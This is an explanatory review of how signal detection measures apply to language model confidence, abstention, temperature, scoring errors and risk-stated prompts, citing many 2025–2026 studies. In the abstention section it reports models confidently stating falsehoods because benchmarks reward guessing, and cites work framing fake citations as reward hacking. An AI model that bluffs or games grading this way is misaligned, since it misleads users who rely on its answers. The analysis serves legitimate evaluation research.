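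The two measures of confidence often differ in how much they change from task to task. DeepSeek's AUC fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words, but its ratio hardly changed, because it was much worse at the missing-word task and its confidence got worse along with its performance. Looking only at AUC, one might conclude that its self-assessment had collapsed.

Differences in d' can't fully explain such gaps in AUC, although Servajean and Servajean attribute the gaps to them. With a finely graded scale and no bias, GPT-5's meta-d' values for the sentiment and speech-or-writing tasks would give AUCs of 0.88 and 0.80. The measured AUCs were 0.87 and 0.73, so the measured drop was almost twice the predicted one. The models used the full confidence scale only in the sentiment task, and in the other tasks Mistral gave almost only two of the five ratings. As with the ROC for true and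 false statements, coarse ratings make the measured area too small.

DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). The AUC is more useful for deciding which answers to double-check, because it measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the ratings could improve without making the model better at the task. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys a literature in which some studies find reflective abilities in language models and others find their confidence judgments far from effective. Some of that disagreement may come from comparing models and tasks with different d'.

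### Questions with no second answer

Most questions to a chat assistant aren't two-way choices. For example, a model asked who wrote a novel answers with a name. Such questions have no signal and noise trials to tell apart, so measures that divide by d' can't be computed for them.

An analyst can make the method fit such questions by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of trial and confidence as the response. But d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. When Cacioli tried this, the remaining differences between ratios closely followed the z-ROC slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.95. They reflected unequal variance rather than how efficiently the models used their evidence.

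An earlier experiment shows that the forced ratio can mislead. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions at two levels of numerical precision. Arts and literature had the lowest ratio of four subject areas at the lower precision (0.61) and the highest at the higher precision (1.54). The subjects' ranking by Type 2 AUC did not change. Cacioli had already used ratios from the low-precision model to choose science for extra training, which failed to improve meta-d' in that subject.

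The ratio can be unreliable even where it is well defined. It is unstable when d', its denominator, is small, and a very accurate model makes few errors from which to estimate it. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) relies mainly on the AUC because its dataset was small and some scores were nearly perfect.

For open questions, Cacioli adopted a measure from Dayan's paper that needs no d'. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence rating removes. If a respondent is right with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is:

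H(p) = -p log₂ p - (1 - p) log₂(1 - p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the respondent is always right or always wrong. In Dayan's example, a person judged the tilt of a striped pattern 998 times and was right 855 times, which gives 0.593 bits. The person had high confidence in 420 judgments, of which 415 were right (0.093 bits), and low confidence in 578, of which 440 were right (0.793 bits). The average of these two values, weighted by the number of judgments, is 0.499 bits. Knowing the confidence therefore removes 0.094 bits, or 16% of the original uncertainty. The share would be 0% for model C and 100% for model D.

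Small samples produce some apparent information by chance. Cacioli estimated this amount by shuffling the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, then subtracted it. The measure also ignores direction. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* counts it as an advantage that the ratings need no particular order, but a model that is more confident in its wrong answers could therefore score as well as one that is more confident in its right ones. Checking the AUC too would reveal this, because it would be below 0.5.

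The information measure also doesn't fully replace the ratio, because it doesn't correct for how good the underlying evidence is. On a two-way task, ideal ratings remove about 6% of the uncertainty at a d' of 1 and about 19% at a d' of 2. Another version from Dayan divides by the ideal amount, but it needs d', so it fails on open questions for the same reason as the ratio. The uncorrected measure still shows how informative the confidence is, and in Cacioli's data it ranked the models exactly as the AUC did.

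### What temperature changes

In the March 2026 study *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli tested whether temperature works like a reward for giving a particular answer, which in people mostly moves the criterion without changing sensitivity. Llama-3-8B (base and instruct) and Mistral-7B-Instruct each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 trials. Cacioli predicted that the AUC would change by no more than 0.016, but it rose by several times that much as accuracy fell. In Llama-3-8B-Base, for example, it went from 0.75 to 0.86 on trivia. The estimated criterion shifted as predicted, but temperature didn't affect only the criterion.

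There was already reason to doubt the analogy, because in a yes-no question temperature divides the answer margin and doesn't add anything to it. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the share of "Yes" answers from 88% to 73% when the margin is 2 and raises it from 12% to 27% when the margin is -2. Both shares move toward 50%, as they would if the answers had become noisier, and the point where "Yes" and "No" are equally likely stays at a margin of zero.

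With open questions, temperature also changes which answer the model writes, which could explain how the AUC can rise without any improvement in self-knowledge. Suppose a model gets 59 of 100 questions right at a low temperature, with an AUC of 0.75. A higher temperature turns 25 of the right answers into slips, such as an unlikely name picked by the random draw. If every slip has a lower probability than every remaining right answer, the AUC rises to about 0.84, even though the model's probabilities separate its old mistakes from its right answers no better than before. Accuracy falls from 59% to 34%, the same drop that Cacioli measured in Llama-3-8B-Base.

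Part of the rise in the other two models may come from the analysis. At low temperatures, Mistral's answers left many of Cacioli's equal-width intervals nearly empty, and the ties this creates lower the measured area. The paper reports that its AUCs were robust to the choice of intervals, but it gives 0.71 for Mistral on trivia at a temperature of 1, while the original analysis in the companion paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gives 0.86. Both papers give 0.84 for Llama-3-8B-Base. In the companion paper's later corrected analysis, the information measure barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 in three of four models and changed noticeably only in Llama-3-8B-Base. That model provides the best evidence that temperature can change Type 2 sensitivity.

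The March paper's values of d_a, the sensitivity measure for curves of unequal width, need particular caution. The paper defines s as the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation, so s should multiply the false-alarm term, but the printed formula puts it on the hit term, as s · z(H) - z(F). In the earlier example, false statements are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and true ones on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.25. The correct formula gives 1.33 at both the strict and the lenient threshold. The printed one gives 1.66 at the strict threshold and 1.06 at the lenient one, so a threshold shift would look like a change in sensitivity.

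This may be only a misprint, but Mistral's numbers are inconsistent too. Its d_a of 1.97 would imply an AUC of 0.92, far above the reported 0.71. Cacioli warns that the choice of intervals probably inflated Mistral's d_a.

### Recognising an answer and judging one's own

The March study also included a four-option test on 2,000 of the trivia questions. Cacioli had predicted that d' from this test would agree with d_a from confidence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 98% correctly, Mistral 95% and Llama-3-8B-Base 80%, with d' values of 3.31, 2.85 and 1.91. The paper reports that d' was about 1.9 higher than d_a on average across subject areas, but in the overall figures the gap is that large only for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It is 0.9 for Mistral and 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Base.

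Cacioli attributes much of the mismatch to scores near 100%, where a tiny change in accuracy makes a large difference to d'. This is a problem for two of the models, but even exact estimates need not agree, because the two tests measure different abilities. The four-option test measures whether a model can recognise the right answer next to three wrong ones, while the confidence test measures whether it can tell the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

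A model can be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones but bad at picking the right answer from a list, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers 30% of open questions correctly with full confidence, and the rest wrongly with none. Its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving an AUC of 1. But if it had to pick at random on the other 70% when given four options, it would score only 47.5%. Another model might recognise every correct answer in a list, and so score 100% with four options, yet give a plausible wrong answer to half of the open questions with the same confidence as when it is right. Its AUC would be 0.5.

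The wrong answers also differ between the tests. In the four-option test, Cacioli chose distractors that resembled the right answer in subject, length and meaning. In the confidence test, the model generated the wrong answers itself because it assigned them high probability. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size judged answers from smaller models more easily, which fits the idea that a model's own errors are especially hard for it to detect.

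### When the scorer makes the mistakes

All Type 2 measures depend on knowing which answers were right. With 168,000 free-form answers to check, Cacioli used an automatic scorer that accepted an answer if it matched one of the listed correct answers or was at least 85% similar to one. If the listed answer were "Paris", the scorer would accept "Paris" but reject "The capital of France is Paris", because too few of the sentence's characters match the listed answer.

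In the March paper, human checks showed that the scorer missed 30% of correct answers. Cacioli argued that this lowered all the scores equally, so comparisons were still valid. A July 2026 correction to the companion paper showed that this was wrong. When checked against 1,200 human judgments, the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models wrote longer answers than others.

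Cacioli changed the scorer to accept any answer that contained a listed correct answer and then repeated the analysis. The results for trivia at a temperature of 1 changed as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed by confidence | z-ROC slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 43% → 48% | 0.29 → 0.30 | 1.18 → 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43% → 56% | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.78 |
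| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54% → 58% | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.86 → 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60% → 63% | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.99 → 1.01 |

The slopes kept their order after the correction, but the main finding did not hold. Before the correction, ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. Mistral had the lowest accuracy and the most informative confidence, but it fell to third place for information after the correction. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from -1.00 to -0.80 on trivia, and it was zero on the other set of questions. With only four models, even -0.80 is weak evidence, since a random order would produce a correlation at least that negative one time in six.

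Confidence was least informative about science and technology in all four models. Filtering by confidence, keeping only the half of the answers with the highest log-probabilities, raised accuracy from 48% to 74% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 63% to 80% for Gemma. Gemma's gain was smaller partly because it started higher. Even perfect confidence could have added only 37 points for Gemma, compared with 48 for Llama-3-8B-Base.

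Unequal scoring errors can look like a difference in sensitivity. Suppose two models differ only in that the second writes shorter answers. Each gets 60 of 100 questions right, with an AUC of 0.80. The scorer wrongly marks 53% of the first model's right answers and 26% of the second's as errors, regardless of confidence. Because these mistakes don't depend on confidence, confidence separates the mismarked answers from the remaining right ones no better than chance. The measured accuracies are 28% and 44%, and the measured AUCs are 0.67 and 0.72. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the second model knows more and is better at judging its own answers.

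Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that scoring errors unrelated to confidence add noise and can pull the AUC toward 0.5, but don't systematically favor any method of measuring uncertainty. This is reassuring when comparing several confidence measures on the same answers, but such errors can still distort a comparison between models if the scorer misses their answers at different rates, as in the calculation above.

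Scoring errors that are related to the model's confidence distort the AUC more than random ones do, and they can also raise it. This seems to have happened with Mistral, whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 after the correction. The right answers that the scorer missed must have tended to have lower log-probabilities than the ones it recognised, because missing a random sample of right answers would have made the uncorrected AUC too low. Counting these low-probability answers as wrong made the log-probabilities look better at detecting errors than they were.

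Santilli and colleagues found the same kind of distortion when they compared eight uncertainty measures under seven scoring methods. Answer length looked competitive as a measure of uncertainty when the scorer relied on word overlap or similarity of meaning, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. They recommend such judges, provided someone first checks them against human ratings. A judge can introduce its own bias if the same model also supplies the confidence estimates.

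Cacioli's corrected scorer also makes mistakes. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18% of the answers it still rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. So small differences between the models in the table could still come from the scoring.

Two-way tasks avoid the problem of matching free text, but their answer keys can also contain errors. GPT-5 got about 95% of the sentiment items right, with a d' of 3.24. If 1% of the human labels were wrong, nearly a fifth of its apparent errors would be right answers, many of them given with high confidence. This could lower meta-d' considerably. But label errors can't explain why the ratios were below 1 in general, because the ratios were no higher on average in the task with the missing "the", where the experimenters had deleted the words themselves and knew the correct answers.

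## Abstention, open answers and the bias toward answering

A model that is less confident when it is wrong can avoid errors by answering only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise saying "I don't know". The choice between "true" and "false" also depends on a threshold, but here the evidence is the model's confidence in its own answer. Raising the threshold prevents more errors but also withholds more right answers.

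### When answering pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

p - k(1 - p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when this expression is above zero, which happens when:

p > k/(1 + k)

| Penalty k | Answer if p is above | Expected score for an answer with p = 60% |
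|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | -0.60 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. A blind guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 points on average, and a penalty of 1/3 point per wrong answer reduces that average to zero.

The rule assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated. Model D from the previous section was right 80% of the time, with a confidence of 95% when right and 60% when wrong. At k = 3, the threshold of 75% falls between these two confidence levels, so model D withholds all its wrong answers and scores 0.80 per question. At k = 1, the threshold is 50%, so it answers every question, including those it gets wrong, and scores 0.60. The loss of 0.20 points per question is due entirely to poor calibration.

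### What accuracy scores reward

Ordinary accuracy is the case k = 0, because a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that this kind of grading helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods.

Part of their argument is about what a model can know. They turn a base model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and they test it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. They prove that a calibrated model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, as long as there are many more possible errors than valid statements. For the birthday of someone who never appeared in the training text, the classifier is wrong half the time, so the model will nearly always generate a wrong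 date. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training could raise the model's threshold for answering so that it abstains on such questions, but its benchmark scores would then fall. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may get a lower rating than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

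They propose adding a penalty to existing benchmarks and stating it in the question, so that the model knows what an error costs. (For a threshold of 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how a simple method for reducing errors affects models' scores. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. With the method, each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results without and with the method. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the scores the paper reports at k = 0 and k = 1.

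| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

In all four models, the method prevented more wrong answers than right ones but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The ranking of the models also depends on the penalty. Without the method, Claude Opus 4.5 is last by 12 points on accuracy but second with a penalty of k = 1, because it abstained on a third of the questions without being asked to. The models ran on default settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison between them.

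The mathematical point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in current models comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and the incentive to answer as causes but doesn't separate them by experiment. The 2026 paper's design compares questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable ones. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest answer differs.

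According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human preferences also rewards confident answers, whether or not they are correct. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to answer. Developers also seem to have some freedom in how often their models abstain. In the table, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 33% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 1%, although their developers faced the same public benchmarks.

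Sources also disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of it on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. The two positions may differ mainly in what counts as a failure, since a model that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood but would also never match the correct answer.

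Some tests do penalise errors. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. That sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which is too low for a question about an elevator's weight limit and perhaps too high for one about what an acronym stands for. Several large exams for people, such as India's engineering entrance exam, have also long penalised wrong answers.

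### The same questions with and without an abstain option

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use confidence to decide when to abstain. The researchers gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each. Another model had written the wrong options. The models first had to pick one of the four. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it, using a separate set of 1,000 questions, to match the models' actual accuracy as closely as possible. The models then saw the original questions again, with a fifth option for abstaining.

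| Model | Right when forced | Right, with option | Wrong, with option | Abstained | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% |

The fitted threshold is the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The researchers estimated it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the abstentions, with confidence and question difficulty as predictors. Around the threshold, abstention became less likely gradually as confidence rose. For GPT-4o, 10 more points of confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than the table suggests, because the coefficients from a fit with confidence as the only predictor put it at 56%.

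These thresholds depend on the prompt as much as on the models. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." Even so, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few to analyse, so the researchers left it out of the main results.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than question difficulty, how easily a search found relevant text, or any single feature of the question's wording. Its standardised effect was 0.99, about ten times that of any of these. But confidence alone left much of the decision unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no better than the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Stated confidence improved the predictions in all four models. In Gemma, the internal activations before the answer also contained information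 about whether the model would abstain that none of the measures captured.

The abstentions were also not very selective. Compared with the forced choice, GPT-4o gave 53% fewer right answers and 63% fewer wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Scoring both conditions with the rule from above shows what this caution was worth:

| Model | k = 1, forced → with option | k = 3, forced → with option |
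|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 → 0.17 | -0.45 → -0.10 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.35 → 0.10 | -0.29 → 0.01 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.32 → 0.24 | -0.37 → -0.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 → 0.10 | -0.80 → -0.52 |

At k = 1, abstaining lowered the scores of three models and made no difference to Gemma's. At k = 3, it helped all four, but three of them would have scored higher by never answering. The prompt didn't mention a penalty, so these scores don't measure whether the models followed instructions. They show that a high abstention rate isn't enough to make a model reliable, because the model also has to abstain on the right questions.

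### Steering confidence in Gemma

A correlation between confidence and abstention could come from something else that affects both. Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly. From questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 on which its best answer was far more probable than the abstain option and 25 on which the gap was small. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activations on 500 other questions.

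Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

Steering mostly changed how many questions Gemma answered. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% with the low-confidence push to 53.7% with the high-confidence one. Right answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%, so only about half of the extra answers were right. At k = 1, the score would have barely changed, from 0.06 to 0.07.

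This shows that something along that direction causes Gemma to answer or abstain, but it is less clear whether that something is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma used greedy decoding, so it abstained whenever the abstain option was the most probable. A shift of probability away from that option is therefore nearly the same thing as the decision to answer, and does little to explain it. The direction also came from a contrast that included the abstain option, so it might represent readiness to answer rather than confidence.

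Behavior alone would not settle the matter either, because a uniform rise in confidence looks the same as a lower threshold.

### Telling a model how sure it must be

In the last part of the experiment, the prompt specified the threshold, T%, which ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Each model had to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, then give the answer if the estimate was above T% and otherwise ask an all-knowing model for help.

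All four models abstained more as T rose, but they did not follow the instruction exactly. A model that did would switch from answering to abstaining when T reached its confidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a T of 46%. This point was 54% for Gemma and 67% for Qwen, so all three were too cautious at that level of confidence. Each 10-point increase in T also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 points.

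The 76% figure that makes DeepSeek look almost ideal applies only to questions that GPT-4o never got right in 20 runs, because the calculation leaves out the effect of question difficulty. At average difficulty, the published coefficients give about 96%, which would make DeepSeek too ready to answer.

Gemma needed a different prompt to produce these results. With the wording that worked for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until T reached 80%, and on about 34% above that, with no significant effect of T overall. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At T = 100%, 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80%, and the main results for Gemma come from the one that reached 100%. Testing only one prompt could therefore have led to the conclusion that Gemma can't abstain on instruction or that it does so reliably, depending on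 the wording.

The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues also shows that models respond to stated stakes, but not enough. Adding only the scoring rule to the question raised the scores at k = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero, even though the question specified when abstaining would be the better choice. Kalai and colleagues concede that a test with a stated rule is less like normal use, because people rarely tell a model how sure it has to be.

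### Three formats, three chances to abstain

A forced-choice test doesn't allow abstention, so lucky guesses raise the score. GPT-4o scored 63.7%, which it could have reached by knowing 52% of the answers and guessing blindly on the rest. The share it actually knew is uncertain because some wrong options were easy to rule out. For example, one question asked who had received an engineering award and listed "Golden Gate" as an option.

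Adding an option such as "unknown" to a multiple-choice question lets a model abstain, but the model can favor or avoid that option because of its position, as it can with any other option. An open question has no such option, but a model can still decline to answer without being told that it may.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compares answer formats using 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Each question follows a short text about two people. For example, the text may describe a boy and a girl in a math class, and the question asks who is bad at math. For half of the questions, the text gives the answer. The rest are ambiguous, so the correct response is that the answer is unknown.

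Three small models answered each question repeatedly. In the closed format, they chose among the two people and an "unknown" option, with the options shown in all six possible orders. In the open format, they wrote their own answers, and a larger model assigned each answer to one of the three options.

For ambiguous questions, the benchmark's bias score runs from -100, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to +100, when every answer follows it. The score is the share of answers that name a person, multiplied by how far those answers lean toward the stereotype. The last column shows an estimate of that lean, calculated by dividing the score by the share.

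| Model | Answered "unknown", closed → open | Bias score, closed → open | Lean when naming a person, closed → open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% → 97.5% | +16.4 → +1.4 | +45 → +56 |
| Llama 8B | 50.1% → 80.8% | +15.7 → +7.9 | +31 → +41 |
| Gemma 12B | 79.0% → 66.3% | +10.8 → +9.2 | +51 → +27 |

In the open format, Mistral went from the most biased of the three models to the least biased. But when it named a person, its answers leaned toward the stereotype at least as much as before. The same is true of Llama, so both models' bias scores fell because they named a person less often. Mistral's open-format figure is imprecise, because it named a person in only 2.5% of cases. Gemma, by contrast, named a person more often in the open format, but its choices were less stereotyped.

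Open answers therefore don't always lead to more abstention. The closed format already had an "unknown" option, so models could abstain in both formats, and the differences come from how they used them. The position of the "unknown" option also affected how often models chose it. Mistral chose it in 83% of cases with one order that listed it first and in 52% with another that listed it between the two people. Gemma chose it most often when it came last.

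In the open format, Gemma's rate of "unknown" answers rose from 55% to 78% when the prompt asked it to explain its reasoning instead of telling it not to. The rate also depends on what counts as abstention. In this study, "unknown" included vague answers, refusals and statements that the text was ambiguous, although a model may refuse a question because of its topic rather than a lack of evidence.

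### Why the hit rate needs the abstention rate

When models can abstain, two models with the same hit rate can behave very differently. Suppose two models judge 100 true and 100 false statements with equally good evidence (a d' of about 1.68). One always answers, and the other answers only when its confidence is at least 80%.

| | True statements: "true" / "false" / "don't know" | False statements: "true" / "false" / "don't know" |
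|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 80 / 20 / 0 | 20 / 80 / 0 |
| Cautious model | 50 / 5 / 45 | 5 / 50 / 45 |

The cautious model's hit rate is 0.50, compared with 0.80 for the bold one. The cautious model called only 5 of the true statements false and abstained on 45. The hit rate counts both as misses, so a lower hit rate alone doesn't mean that the model knew less.

Leaving out the abstentions is misleading in the other direction. On the statements it answered, the cautious model has a hit rate of 50/55, or 0.91, and a false-alarm rate of 0.09. These rates give a d' of 2.67, which makes its evidence look far better than the bold model's when it has only skipped the hard statements.

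A better method is to treat "don't know" as the middle step of a three-step confidence rating. Counting only "true" as acceptance gives an H of 0.50 and an F of 0.05. Also counting "don't know" gives an H of 0.95 and an F of 0.50. Both points have a d' of 1.64, the same as the bold model's apart from rounding. This works as long as the model abstains because its evidence is weak. If it abstains on certain topics regardless of the evidence, "don't know" has no fixed place on the scale.

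Which model is more useful depends on the penalty:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Cautious model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two models tie at k = 2. If an evaluator reports the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can calculate the score for whatever penalty suits their purpose, which they can't do from a single accuracy figure.

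Abstention also has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate when some questions have no answer. In the gender study, the ambiguous questions can serve as signal trials, with "unknown" as the "signal" answer, so the "unknown" rates in the table above are hit rates. False alarms are "unknown" answers to questions whose text gave the answer. Merzlyakova and colleagues report how many of each model's 7,200 open answers counted as "unknown" in total, and subtracting the hits gives the number of false alarms.

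| Model, open answers | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.975 | 0.28 | 2.6 | -0.7 |
| Llama 8B | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.66 | 0.08 | 1.8 | +0.5 |

Mistral handled ambiguous questions almost perfectly, but it also failed to commit to an answer on more than a quarter of the questions it could have answered from the text. Llama and Gemma have almost the same d', so they were about equally good at recognising ambiguity. Llama's hit rate was higher because Gemma required more evidence of ambiguity before abstaining. The larger model that sorted the answers sometimes labelled them "unknown" by mistake, so small differences between these figures mean little.

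## Prompts, stakes and steering: what moves only the threshold

Splitting performance into d' and c is useful only if the two can change separately. New incentives, a stated base rate or different wording should change c but not d', while better or worse evidence should change d'. Checking whether this holds is called a test of selective influence.

Psychologists usually run the test by changing how common signals are or how heavily errors are penalized. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, some participants got nine times as many trials with a stimulus as without one, and others were penalized five times as heavily for a miss as for a false alarm. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* describes two studies that told people how likely a barely noticeable stimulus was. In both, c was 0.21 lower when the stimulus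 was likely.

*Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* reports an experiment in which people received a cue about what to expect, either before the stimulus appeared or after it had gone. A late cue can't change what someone saw, but it influenced the answers more than an early one. Sensitivity was the same with both. The result contradicts critics of signal detection theory who had claimed that people don't move their criteria at all.

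Language models allow a similar control. As Laubrock explains, a model's internal state at each position in a prompt can depend on earlier positions but not later ones. A sentence about stakes placed after an item therefore can't change the states computed for the item, although it can change how the model uses them.

The theory also predicts how far the threshold should move. Under the equal-variance model, with both kinds of item equally common, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

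c = ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) / d'

The stakes should shift the threshold more when the evidence is weaker. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is -0.80 for a respondent with a d' of 2 and -1.61 for one with a d' of 1.

### How to show that nothing changed

Showing that d' stayed the same is the harder half of the test. Many studies report that a change in d' was "not significant", which means only that the data are compatible with no change. They may also be compatible with a large change.

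Suppose a model judges 100 true and 100 false statements under each of two prompts, and the estimated d' is exactly 2 both times. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from -0.59 to +0.59. The second prompt could therefore have reduced the model's sensitivity by a quarter, even though the estimates are identical.

In an equivalence test, the evaluator first decides how large a change would matter, then checks whether the whole interval lies inside that bound. Servajean and Servajean use a bound of ±0.1 for both d' and c. They call a change negligible if its interval lies entirely inside the bound, practically significant if entirely outside, and inconclusive if it overlaps the edge. The bound is strict, since a change of 0.1 from a d' of 2 alters an unbiased model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. In the example above, getting the interval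 inside the bound would take about 3,500 statements of each kind under each prompt. Using the same statements under both prompts reduces that number, because some of the error from the choice of statements cancels.

Language models meet this standard only roughly. Laubrock changed the order of the answer options and the stated share of AI texts, neither of which should affect sensitivity, and concluded that selective influence "held approximately". On average, d' changed by 0.14, and the interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of 72 comparisons. Changing the temperature meets the standard less well, because it also makes sampled answers noisier.

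### Telling a model that one answer is risky

Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 the same three tasks they had used to measure confidence. This time they either left risk out of the prompt or stated in it that one of the two answers carried a high risk. Each model judged 20,000 items per condition in the sentiment task and 10,000 in the other two.

If we treat the second of the two answers as the "signal" answer, c should fall when the first answer is risky and rise when the second is.

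| Task | Model | c, first answer risky | c, no risk stated | c, second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | -0.63 | +0.25 | +0.93 |
| | DeepSeek | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| | Mistral | +0.14 | +0.39 | +0.70 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | -1.21 | -0.13 | +1.00 |
| | DeepSeek | -0.43 | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| | Mistral | -0.27 | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | -1.43 | -0.03 | +0.77 |
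| | DeepSeek | +0.39 | +0.36 | +0.83 |
| | Mistral | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.57 |

The criterion c moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 27 pairwise comparisons between the three conditions. In three of those 25, the shift was too small or too uncertain to clear the ±0.1 bound.

The models differed greatly in how strongly they reacted. The formula for the best criterion can convert these shifts into changes in the weight given to an error. In the sentiment task, all three models had a d' of about 3.2 when they also rated their confidence. If d' was similar here, GPT-5 behaved as though the risky error had become about 9 to 17 times as serious, Mistral 2 to 3 times and DeepSeek only 1.3 to 1.4 times. The prompts gave no figures, so none of these reactions is wrong, but a user who writes "high risk" will get very different amounts of caution from different models.

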